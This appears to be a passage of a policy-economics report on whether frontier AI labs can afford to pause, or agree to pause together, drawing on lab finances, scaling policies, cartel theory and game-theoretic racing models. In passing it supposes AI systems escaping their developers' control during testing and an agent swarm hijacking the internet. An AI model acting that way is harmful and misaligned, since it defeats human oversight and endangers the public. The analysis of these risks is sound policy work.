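Suppose Anthropic stopped developing new models for six months but kept selling its existing ones. At the third-quarter rate, it would take in about $34 billion. Some customers would leave for stronger models. If revenue fell by a fifth as a result, Anthropic would take in about $7 billion less.

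Half a year of obligations comes to about $35 billion. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers, so about 80% of its computing went into future models. If that split still holds, about $28 billion of the $35 billion would pay for work that the halt suspends. What the halt costs then depends on how much of that $28 billion Anthropic has to pay anyway:

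| Part of the $28 billion that is fixed | Revenue lost | Computing costs saved | Net result over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7 billion | $28 billion | $21 billion better off |
| Three quarters | $7 billion | $7 billion | No change |
| All | $7 billion | $0 | $7 billion worse off |

A lab that rents computers by the day would have more cash after the halt than if it had carried on. A lab with long contracts loses the same customers but saves nothing. (The one-fifth fall in revenue is a guess, and a different guess would change every row by the same amount.)

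Anthropic is probably somewhere between the extremes. It also rents capacity for short periods, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, blames those rentals for turning a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss. A lab could drop that capacity quickly. It could also use idle chips for safety research or transfer them to someone else. But at least $389.9 billion of Anthropic's cloud commitments are with Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft, and Alphabet and SpaceXAI run rival labs. If Anthropic halted and returned capacity to these suppliers to save money, it might speed up its substitutes.

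The table leaves out lost growth, which may well be the larger cost. Anthropic earned more in the third quarter than in the first half of the year, and a customer who moves to a rival during the halt may not come back.

Still, Anthropic could stop for six months without going bankrupt. By Mowshowitz's account, it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Its cash on hand plus the money from the offering comes to about $212 billion, which would cover roughly two years of obligations with no revenue, not counting salaries and other costs. The more serious difficulty is that its bills for 2028 and after are sized for a much bigger company, and each month of a halt would make it harder to grow that large.

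Investors didn't seem to mind a short delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on November 30, when Amodei announced that the company would put off training its next model by at least six weeks. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had been going around that weekend. One day's trading isn't enough to separate the effect of the rumors from that of the delay. A delay that might end in January is also a much weaker test of shareholders than a halt with no end date.

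### Investors and staff can go elsewhere

If Alder halts, its shareholders can sell their shares and buy Birch's instead. This doesn't take any cash out of Alder, because other investors buy the shares they sell. But it lowers the value of Alder's shares, which hurts Alder later when it wants to raise more money or pay staff in shares. Investors who haven't yet chosen a lab can fund Birch from the start.

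Large investors can back competing labs at the same time. Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. New companies can also raise money quickly. Mira Murati left OpenAI, where she was chief technology officer, in 2024 and founded Thinking Machines, which raised about $2 billion in 2025 before it had released a product. Anthropic was also founded by former OpenAI employees, who, according to Firstpost, once championed responsible AI development. Their departure created a lab that cared more about safety, but it also gave OpenAI one of its strongest competitors. If Alder's staff leave because they think Alder is reckless, they may also start a competing lab.

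Staff who own shares can resist a halt without leaving. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. The staff had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, although loyalty to Altman and anger at a badly explained decision probably mattered too. The board had accused Altman of not being candid with it and had not ordered a halt. But a board that did order one would face the same threat, and probably a stronger one, because the halt itself would make the staff's shares less valuable.

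Some staff resist this pressure. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the company over safety, spoke at a protest outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. But people who leave can no longer influence decisions from inside, and the staff who remain may be those least concerned about the speed of development.

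### What directors may lawfully do

Directors of an ordinary American company owe duties to the company and its shareholders, but courts rarely overrule a business decision made carefully and in good faith. Directors could therefore halt a project because they feared that a disaster would ruin the company. They take a greater legal risk if they admit that a halt will make shareholders permanently poorer and order it anyway for the public's sake. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a defensive measure that Craigslist's directors had adopted to protect the site's public-service culture, because they had not adopted it to make the company more valuable to its shareholders.

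Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. They can therefore choose an expensive halt without a profit motive, but they can also decide against one, because the law doesn't rank these interests. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors strike this balance, so the people a dangerous model might hurt cannot.

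A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements protect management from a shareholder revolt, which is an obstacle to restraint at many companies. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Final control therefore rests with people whose wealth depends heavily on Anthropic's share price. The trust is not known to have forced a halt that management didn't want. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation with a trust when it signed contracts worth $900 billion, so neither arrangement prevented it from taking on the obligations that now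 make stopping expensive.

OpenAI's non-profit board had full legal control of the company in 2023, but it had to reinstate Sam Altman less than a week after firing him because the staff could leave to work elsewhere. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the renamed OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint the for-profit company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. The committee's legal authority might not be enough to make such a decision last if the staff could again leave for another company.

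### Promises that depend on competitors

In 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a policy tying its safety measures to how dangerous its models had become. The policy listed capability levels and the protections each would need. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

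Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the unconditional promise. In the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits to a delay only in two situations. Both concern models able to replace its entire research staff or to double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This lasts only while it believes that it has a significant lead.
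- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Suppose Anthropic is level with a careless rival. The 2023 policy required it to stop if its own protections were inadequate, but neither commitment in the 2026 policy applies in this case. Anthropic clarified in an April revision that it would still "strongly consider" pausing, but it no longer promises to.

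Other labs have competitor clauses too. When OpenAI announced the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm, and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework was vaguer. It recommended some protections for the whole industry and said that whether the company adopted them might depend on whether others did. Outsiders can often check the rival release that OpenAI's clause depends on, but Google DeepMind's clause depends on a judgment about the whole field.

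Anthropic's reason for the change is the substitution problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

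The argument is strong on timing. A lone halt delays a technology only by the halting lab's lead, so a promise that ends when the lead ends loses very little delay. The argument is weaker if much of the danger comes from each lab's own models. An AI system that escapes from Anthropic's computers does its damage whether or not OpenAI has a similar one, and a pause at Anthropic would have prevented the escape. Gan's scenario assumes separate dangers of this kind, so in it one lab that nearly stops lowers the risk a good deal even while its rivals continue.

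The critics object that competition is fiercest when models become most dangerous, so a promise that lapses under competition is likely to lapse when people need it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the abandoned commitments include one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and he treats the change as a question of whether anyone can trust Anthropic's future promises. The new wording also lets Anthropic decide whether its lead is significant and whether the evidence about its rivals is clear. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to decide and will have to use its best judgment. It has $70.7 billion to pay in the next year, which gives it a strong reason to find that its rivals are close behind.

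Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new policy, answered in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar ones. He acknowledged that readers could easily have got the impression that the company had bound itself to keep them. This is a fair defence against the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but it also means the promise was never as firm as many people believed, and that the old policy might have given way under the same pressure.

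A company can do more than the clauses require. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators regardless, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic delayed a training run on its own, though no clause required it to. It also plans to publish proposals on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

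### When safety pays

Commercial competition can sometimes favor safety. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. He has an incentive to tell the story this way, but it is plausible because labs compete hard for a small number of people. The effect should be strongest for practices that a rival can copy without giving up much. A rival that loses three recruits over its testing methods may improve its tests, but it is hard to imagine it giving up six months of growth to win them back.

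*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines when the profit motive leads companies to invest in safety. In its model, one lab supplies an AI system to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. Both the lab and the agencies can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training.

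The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it win customers from the others, so part of its gain comes at their expense. The lab may spend too little, because its safety work helps every agency but it has to bargain with each of them over fees, and so it keeps only part of the value it creates for them.

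Penalties improve safety in this model. If accidents are inversely proportional to the amount of safety training, and the agencies do the last of that training, the amount grows with the square root of the cost of an accident in Tsoy's formula. Doubling the cost would then increase safety training by 41% and reduce accidents by 29%. Minimum standards never reduce safety spending in the model, although very strict ones could make the agencies stop using AI or drive the lab out of the market.

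Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller, repeated errors that more training can reduce. The main model also has only one lab, so no agency can switch to a cheaper and less careful one. Within those limits, the result fits what companies seem to do. A business that buys a chatbot soon notices whether it insults people, and will pay for one that doesn't. But the business can't tell whether the lab's next model might escape human control, and if that happened, most of the harm would fall on other people.

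The threat of lawsuits also does least to discourage the most harmful accidents, because a court can't collect more than a company owns. Once damages exceed that amount, a disaster ten times as large costs the lab's shareholders nothing extra.

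## When competing companies can hold back together

Competitors can punish each other without a court. If Alder breaks an agreement to hold back, Birch can stop holding back too, and fear of that may keep Alder to its word. Economists learned when this works by studying cartels, groups of companies that agree to keep prices high instead of competing. Although a cartel harms its customers and a joint slowdown in AI might protect them, members of both are tempted to break the agreement while everyone else keeps it.

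### How patient the members must be

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, sets out the standard result. N companies make the same product at the same cost. At the agreed high price they earn π together in each period, so each gets π/N. A company that slightly undercuts the others takes every customer and earns the whole π, but only for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again.

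Let δ be the weight a company puts on the next period, so that at a δ of 0.9 it values a dollar next period at 90 cents today. Keeping the agreement is worth π/N × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals π / (N(1 − δ)). Cheating is worth π. The company keeps the agreement if

1 / (N(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, so δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

Two companies need a discount factor δ of at least 1/2, three need 2/3 and six need 5/6. Each extra member reduces what a company earns by keeping to the agreement, while a company that cheats still captures the whole market.

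These thresholds are easier to meet than they look. A "period" here is the time the other companies take to notice the cheating and respond. If companies discount the future at 10% a year, an agreement among three of them could hold even if that took just over four years, and an agreement among six could hold if it took just under two. On this arithmetic, the handful of top AI labs ought to be able to sustain an agreement easily.

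Agreements to hold back can be harder to sustain than the basic result suggests. A company with a small share of the market gains more by cheating and loses less when the agreement collapses. If its share is s, it needs a δ of at least 1 − s, or 0.9 for a company with a tenth of the market. Innovation also weakens agreements, and it is a bigger factor in frontier AI than in cement or sugar. Suppose that in each period there is a probability ρ that one of two companies makes a breakthrough that drives the other out. The threshold for δ then rises from 1/2 to 1 / (2(1 − ρ)), which is 0.625 if ρ is 20%. If ρ is 50%, no amount of patience is enough, because neither company expects to last long enough to benefit from keeping the agreement.

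Companies may also be unable to tell cheating from bad luck. If Birch loses its customers, Alder may have undercut it, or demand may have fallen. Ivaldi and colleagues show that the companies must sometimes fight a price war even when nobody cheated, since otherwise everyone would cheat and blame weak demand. Labs that had agreed to slow down would have a similar problem if one of them suddenly released a much better model, because the others might not know whether it had broken its promise or its researchers had had a good idea.

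Outsiders weaken an agreement even if every member is honest. Suppose that in each period a newcomer arrives with probability µ and competes the profits away. A member that cheats today still gets the full reward but has less to lose, because a newcomer might have destroyed the future profits anyway. For two companies the threshold becomes 1 / (2 − µ). If µ is 1/2, the threshold is 2/3, the same as with a permanent third member. As µ approaches 1, the agreement becomes impossible. High prices also attract newcomers, so a successful cartel tends to raise µ.

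### How long real cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow (2006) found in *What Determines Cartel Success?* that the average life of a cartel ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across nine samples, and was typically about five years. Many cartels collapse within a year, many others last between five and ten years, and a few last for decades. The De Beers diamond cartel went a century before its first breakdown. Burnier da Silveira (2025) found a similar spread in *The Determinants of Cartel Duration in Brazil*. The 120 cartels that Brazil's competition authority had punished by the end of 2022 lasted four years on average, but about a fifth of them lasted less than three months.

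Most of these are cartels that were discovered. Knowledge at Wharton's *Are Antitrust Officials Using a Flawed Framework to Find Cartels* raises the question of whether they resemble the undiscovered ones. Successful cartels may be better at hiding, and an attempt that failed within a week may have left no trace. The evidence shows that some agreements between competitors don't collapse immediately, but it can't show how often a new one will last.

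Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels end most often because outsiders enter the market or members fail to agree on new terms when conditions change. Cheating is a less common cause. Members of successful cartels work hard to monitor each other. In seven of the 19 industries in Levenstein and Suslow's case studies, members sold through a joint agency, so no company could secretly cut its own price. The citric acid cartel of the early 1990s shared monthly sales figures, and a company that had sold more than its quota had to buy acid the next year from a member that had sold less. Members also learn from earlier attempts. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success, formed a cartel in 1894, and then formed another in 1906 that lasted fifty years.

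*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) separates cartels that the authorities ended from those that collapsed because of defection, disagreements or new competitors. It reports that cartels with a plan for handling changes in demand were much less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. In the paper's words, "cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." This is consistent with the theory that the threat of punishment sustains cooperation, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. But it suggests that, besides threatening to resume the race, AI labs would need an agreed way to correct an overshoot, such as a longer pause for the lab that went too far.

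Some evidence suggests that patience matters too. The 2011 study found that changes in members' own discount rates affected how long cartels lasted, but that market interest rates didn't. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) looked at more than 500 American cartels and found that break-ups were more likely when real interest rates were high. The results conflict on interest rates, but both fit the idea that companies in a hurry for money are less reliable partners. An AI lab with tens of billions of dollars in bills due next year may be in that position.

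### When the danger does the work

Cartel members earn more by holding back, whereas AI labs that slow down usually earn less in exchange for a lower chance of disaster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when the reduction in risk is large enough for two profit-seeking companies to slow down without a government forcing them.

Each company chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. At full speed, it gains one unit of capability per unit of time. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g, less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A company is racing when it goes at full speed,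 and pacing when it stays level with the threshold by going at speed g.

In the model, a company's profit grows by a for each unit of its own progress and shrinks by b for each unit of its rival's. By assumption, a is larger than b, so if both companies advance equally, each one's profit grows by a − b per unit of progress.

With a constant hazard above the threshold, there are two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(a − b), racing can last and permanent joint pacing can't.
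- Between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, either can last.
- Above (1 − g)a, pacing can last and mutual racing can't.

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two growth rates. Profits grow at a − b when both companies race and at g(a − b) when both pace. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(a − b) to growth but exposes them to the hazard. If the hazard is smaller than the extra growth, each company prefers a race to joint pacing. It can also secure at least the racing payoff by going at full speed, whatever its rival does.

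The upper cutoff concerns a company whose rival will never slow down. Suppose Alder is slightly ahead and exactly level with the threshold, while Birch races behind it. If Alder slows to speed g, it loses (1 − g)a of profit growth but faces no hazard until Birch catches up. Birch's progress is the same either way, so b doesn't affect Alder's choice. When the hazard is above (1 − g)a, Alder gains by slowing down for a while even if Birch never does, so a permanent race between the two cannot be sustained.

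If a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. The table uses these values and a discount rate of 3, which Fudenberg and Koh use in their illustrations. It shows the value of each outcome per unit of a company's starting profit, assuming the companies start level with each other and with the threshold.

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
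| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Only racing |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.37 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Only pacing |

At a hazard of 0.7, both companies would be better off pacing, but they may still race, depending on what each expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples from this middle range, a company with a small lead that slows down against a determined racer ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. This loss is small, but it makes slowing down a mistake unless the rival will respond.

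Pacing also requires a leading lab to give up its whole lead, which it may hate. The leader holds to the threshold while the follower races until it draws level and only then slows down.

The companies must also start close to the threshold. If their models are well above it, they have to stop and wait for safety work to catch up, and in the meantime they grow more slowly and still face the hazard. With the numbers above, two evenly matched companies will wait at most 0.07 units of time at a hazard of 0.7, and 0.19 at a hazard of 1.2. If a unit is one year, that is 26 and 68 days. The discount rate of 3 makes these companies extremely impatient, and more patient ones would wait longer. Still, a high hazard isn't enough to produce a pause if the safety work is years behind.

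Faster safety work makes it easier for companies to hold back. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. At a hazard of 0.3, where only racing was possible before, pacing becomes possible too, and at 0.7 mutual racing can no longer last. Companies give up less by pacing when the safe speed is higher, so a lower hazard is enough for them to accept it. This is a good argument for funding safety research even if one expects the labs to go as fast as they can get away with.

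### Hidden progress and slow detection

In the model so far, each company immediately sees what the other is doing. Real labs keep models private for months, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos Preview from most potential users. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a monitoring lag, L, during which a company's new capability is invisible to its rival and earns nothing.

A company that secretly speeds up from g to 1 builds a lead of (1 − g)L before anyone knows. Its rival then starts racing as well, but since both now go at full speed, the cheat keeps its lead until disaster strikes. A longer lag means a bigger lead, and at some length cheating becomes worth the race that follows. Solving the paper's condition for a = 2, b = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3 gives the longest lag that pacing can bear:

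| Hazard | Longest lag, in units of time | If a unit is one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 5 weeks |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 10 weeks |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 18 weeks |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 32 weeks |
| 1.0 or more | No limit | Any lag |

The exact number of weeks depends heavily on the invented inputs, but the pattern should hold more widely. Companies that are only just worried enough to pace need to learn about each other's internal progress almost immediately. Anything that reveals this progress sooner, such as an outside evaluator inside each lab, makes pacing possible at lower hazards. Pacing still isn't certain, because joint racing remains a possible outcome at every lag in this version of the model.

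This version probably understates the danger of hidden models, because it treats a model as harmless until the company deploys it. A system that escapes during internal testing could do its damage before any customer has seen it.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models two companies that can each stop only once, and permanently. The danger comes from advancing the technology, not from having it, so it ends when both stop. If each company sees immediately when the other has stopped, both eventually stop, though competition can lead them to advance the technology a long way first. In one example, two equally advanced companies would stop when the hazard reached 0.3 if they always split the market evenly, but may continue until it reaches 0.8 if a better model wins customers from the rival. If detection is slow enough, one possible outcome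 is that neither ever stops and disaster is certain, because a company that stopped first would be behind for too long before its rival found out and stopped too.

The paper also examines trust, meaning each company's belief that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If it is middling, they might stop immediately or never. If it is high, two sensible companies are very unlikely to race forever. At middling trust, faster detection can ruin an agreement to stop immediately, because Alder may prefer to wait for Birch to stop first if it can quickly see whether Birch has done so. Stopping becomes safe again only if detection gets faster still.

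### A third lab, and other things the models omit

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies and does not allow others to enter. The evidence on cartels suggests that this is its most serious omission, because outsiders are one of the two most common reasons that agreements between competitors end. Suppose two labs slow to half speed while an outsider, six months behind, continues at full speed. The outsider catches up after a year. From then on it sets the frontier and therefore the danger, so the two labs' restraint no longer protects anyone, including the labs themselves.

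A larger group of companies can still hold back together if all of them are in the agreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh explain why competing companies eventually stop, and note that their argument extends to any number of companies if everyone sees every stop immediately. The last company still racing prefers to stop because it has nobody left to race, so each earlier company can stop knowing that the rest will see it and stop in turn. This reasoning fails if one company isn't watching or doesn't care.

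The model also counts only disasters that ruin both companies. The risk of an accident that killed thousands of people but left Alder and Birch in business would not make either of them hold back. On the other hand, the only losses it counts are lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies also cared about the harm to everyone else. The people who run a lab would also lose much more than money in a real catastrophe.

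Finally, both companies know the hazard and agree on it. In reality, nobody knows it.

### Is it really that hard?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". If both meant it, they were describing the middle range, where each company would hold back if the others did.

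Grace had this kind of agreement in mind when she asked in April what stops a few very capable lab heads from pausing together. She notes that they include a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. She suspects they could work out the details of verification and policing if they tried. On China, she asks whether the obstacle is that the lab heads don't have its leader's phone number, that he won't talk to them, or that they have nothing he wants.

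The theory gives her some support. A small group needs less patience to keep an agreement than a large one, and in the middle range the obstacle is what each company expects the others to do, which a few people can change by meeting. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, a post urging them to back a public call to prohibit superintelligence, calls the lab heads' insistence that coordination could never happen "an awfully convenient belief". Its convenience is a fair reason for suspicion, but the belief could still be true.

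The most persuasive reply from readers of Grace's post is that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis may keep their positions only as long as their companies make progress, and that even Musk, who owns more of his, needs capital from people who expect growth. But this reply is weaker for a joint pause than for a pause by one company. In 2023, OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave because Microsoft had offered them jobs. If every top lab paused, unhappy engineers and investors would have fewer places to go, at least until somebody founded a new lab.

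Another reply is that each lab head may overestimate their own chance of winning, as governments have before wars, and so see less reason to settle. One reader suggested that two labs might reject an even split of the world's resources in favor of a gamble in which each has a 49% chance of getting everything and there is a 2% chance of destroying the world. That gamble is slightly worse than the split for anyone who values having everything twice as much as having half. It appeals only to someone who values having everything more than that, or who thinks that sharing can't last. A settlement with such a person would be very difficult, even with only a few people negotiating.

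A third reader thought that the people in charge would stop only when they were frightened of what they were building, and that they were not yet frightened. In the terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard they perceive is still below the cutoff.

### When the companies disagree about the danger

When two companies disagree about the hazard, the less worried one determines whether both pace. Suppose Alder puts the hazard at 0.7 and Birch puts it at 0.3, with the same profits as before. Alder would gladly pace if Birch did, but Birch expects 0.43 from racing and 0.40 from pacing, so no promise, threat or inspection will persuade it to pace permanently.

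Making Alder more frightened doesn't help. Even at a hazard of 1.2, a company level with a determined racer gains nothing by slowing down alone, because the racer sets the frontier and the danger stays the same. Alder would race too, while believing that a disaster was likely. If Birch instead came to believe that the hazard was 0.6, pacing would become possible, but only with a monitoring lag of five weeks or less, even though Alder could tolerate ten.

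Disagreement also damages trust. To Alder, a rival that sincerely thinks AI is safe looks much like the kind of rival in *Racing to Ruin* that never stops. As one reply to Grace describes this situation, a lab that thinks its own methods will probably keep AI under control is mostly in a contest for power, and slowing down gives some of that power away. It would be worse if Anthropic were nearly certain that a superintelligence built by xAI would be uncontrollable, because Anthropic might then want to build one first even at a 50% risk of losing control of it. The model can't represent this belief, because its hazard depends on how advanced the leading system is, not on who built it.

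Many people's estimates of the danger are too low for pacing to sustain itself. Suppose a lab's leaders expect a 10% chance of disaster spread evenly over five years of racing, or about 2% a year. If they care only about profit, they will prefer joint pacing only if racing adds less than about two percentage points a year to their profit growth. Given how fast Anthropic has been growing, racing probably adds far more. Leaders who think the chance is 70%, or who also count their own lives and everyone else's, could prefer pacing even with the same profits at stake.

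Evidence about the danger can therefore change what companies can agree on, as well as what they want. A frightening incident that every lab saw might move several of them across the cutoff together. If only one lab saw it, that lab would have a reason to publish what it knew, because its worry would do little to help negotiations until its rivals were worried too.

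## The attempt at a joint slowdown in 2026 and competition law

Between June and September 2026, the heads of four rival American labs said publicly that AI development should slow down, but they never agreed on how fast it should go. One obstacle was that the president opposed new rules. Another was American competition law, which can make it illegal for competitors to promise each other to hold back products.

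### An offer in June and a letter in July

In early June Anthropic published an essay on "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design and train their own successors without human help. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, wrote the essay (Quartz, 2026). They thought AI had not reached recursive self-improvement but might do so sooner than most institutions are prepared for (Fortune, 2026). They wanted a mechanism for labs and governments to slow or pause frontier development together (Quartz, 2026).

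Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, lists the conditions for this. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. The labs would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Clark and Favaro argued that a pause by one lab would only change which lab was in front, and that letting the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

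In an earlier appeal, made in 2023 without any such arrangements, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked every lab to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no lab paused. Felstead attributes this to the labs' lack of confidence that others would follow.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that lab employees published on July 28, called on the US government to support work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for a slowdown if one ever becomes necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,300 by September, according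 to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but this committed neither company to slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI also said that week that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In early September his colleague Jakub Pachocki went further. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend.) Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards.

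### Nine hours on a Saturday

At 10 a.m. on September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. Since about that summer, AI had been helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress had become drastically faster. Attacks by OpenAI's swarm of agents had also alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

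In 2023 he saw little sense in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He now thought an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei did not propose to stop training. Under his plan, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan had three steps:

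- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives an outside team, such as the evaluation group METR, the kind of continuing access that an employee has. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.
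- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American labs slow down by more than their lead. This limit on how far the democracies can go alone is the delay bound again. Most measurements earlier in the year put the lead at between four and eight months, so coordination among American labs would probably not provide the year or two that Amodei wanted. A delay that long would require the third step of the plan, or Chinese labs that slow down when they have less to copy.

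Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

The endorsements left out almost everything that would make an agreement enforceable, including a speed and a way to measure it. The clearest commitment was on evaluators. According to Huamani and Chan, Altman called them a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt them too. Berkowitz doubted that the companies agreed on what "slow" meant, and noted that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

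The timing also made people suspicious. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that endorsing safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself at all, and thought people should take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough" to stop trusting him with so much power.

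David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written for their own benefit. The challenge was fair in one respect, because no law stops a lab from slowing down alone. But a lab that believes slowing down alone would mostly help its rivals can refuse to do so and still sincerely want a joint slowdown.

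### The White House accord

Trump did not want to slow the industry. By September 16, Huamani and Chan had listed his pushback among the obstacles to a slowdown. On September 29 he vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he says will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. The same day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

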